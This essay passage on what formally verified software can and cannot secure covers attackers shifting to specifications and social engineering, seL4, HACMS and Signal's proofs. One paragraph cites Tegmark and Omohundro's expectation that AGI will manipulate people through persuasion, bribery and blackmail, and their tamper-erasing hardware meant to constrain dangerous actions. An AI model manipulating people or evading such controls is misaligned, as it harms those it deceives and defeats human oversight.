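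Making proofs easier to produce may not lead to wide use of verified software. Developers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for protecting web connections, but few people adopted it. AI may also write formal models badly. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that such a model can be correct but very hard to prove anything about.

The same abilities that make proofs easier to produce also help attackers find what the proofs leave out. The defender has a lasting advantage within the model that a proof uses. Once someone has proved that a program has no buffer overflows, a better bug-finder gains nothing by looking for one, at least until the code changes. But attackers and defenders would still compete over specifications, processors and the problems that cryptography assumes are hard, so Ammann's hope that verified software could end their contest in cyberspace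 altogether seems too optimistic. Defenders can also use AI to search for weaknesses in these areas, and they have an advantage if they get the stronger AI models first, but finding no weaknesses doesn't prove that there are none.

### Where attackers go instead

If more components have proofs, attackers will direct more of their effort elsewhere. Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, said in 2009 that it took 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", and that an attacker would have to look at the assumptions instead. A proof is worth less if attackers already had an easier route. For example, if attacking a kernel would cost $1 million and tricking an administrator into revealing a password would cost $10,000, the cheapest attack would still cost $10,000 after the kernel was proved correct.

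A proof is much more valuable if it makes easy attacks useless. The camera software on the HACMS quadcopter was as vulnerable as before, but breaking into it no longer gave attackers control of the aircraft.

Signal's encryption has a similar effect on investigators. In October 2026 a US prosecutor's office subpoenaed account information for four phone numbers. Only one had an account, and Signal could say only when it was created and the date it last connected. Signal says that such requests increasingly focus on the little data it collects. Anyone who wants the messages has to get access to a phone or persuade someone in the conversation to share them. Robinson points out that a phone's operating system can read a message before the app encrypts it, so he would put the encryption on a separate device.

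The Signal proofs also assume that both people already have each other's genuine identity keys, so the theorems don't protect against an attacker who impersonates a friend at first contact. This attack takes skill at deceiving people, which the proofs' attacker models don't limit.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGI to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail, and they worry about small groups with the power to launch nuclear weapons. They propose secure hardware that would allow a dangerous action only under precisely specified conditions. The hardware would erase its keys if it detected tampering, although they note that an attacker could exploit this to disable it.

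People would still have to write those conditions and vote on changes to them. An attacker who couldn't forge a proof or open the hardware could try to persuade the voters to approve a harmful rule. If they approved it, the hardware would enforce it correctly.
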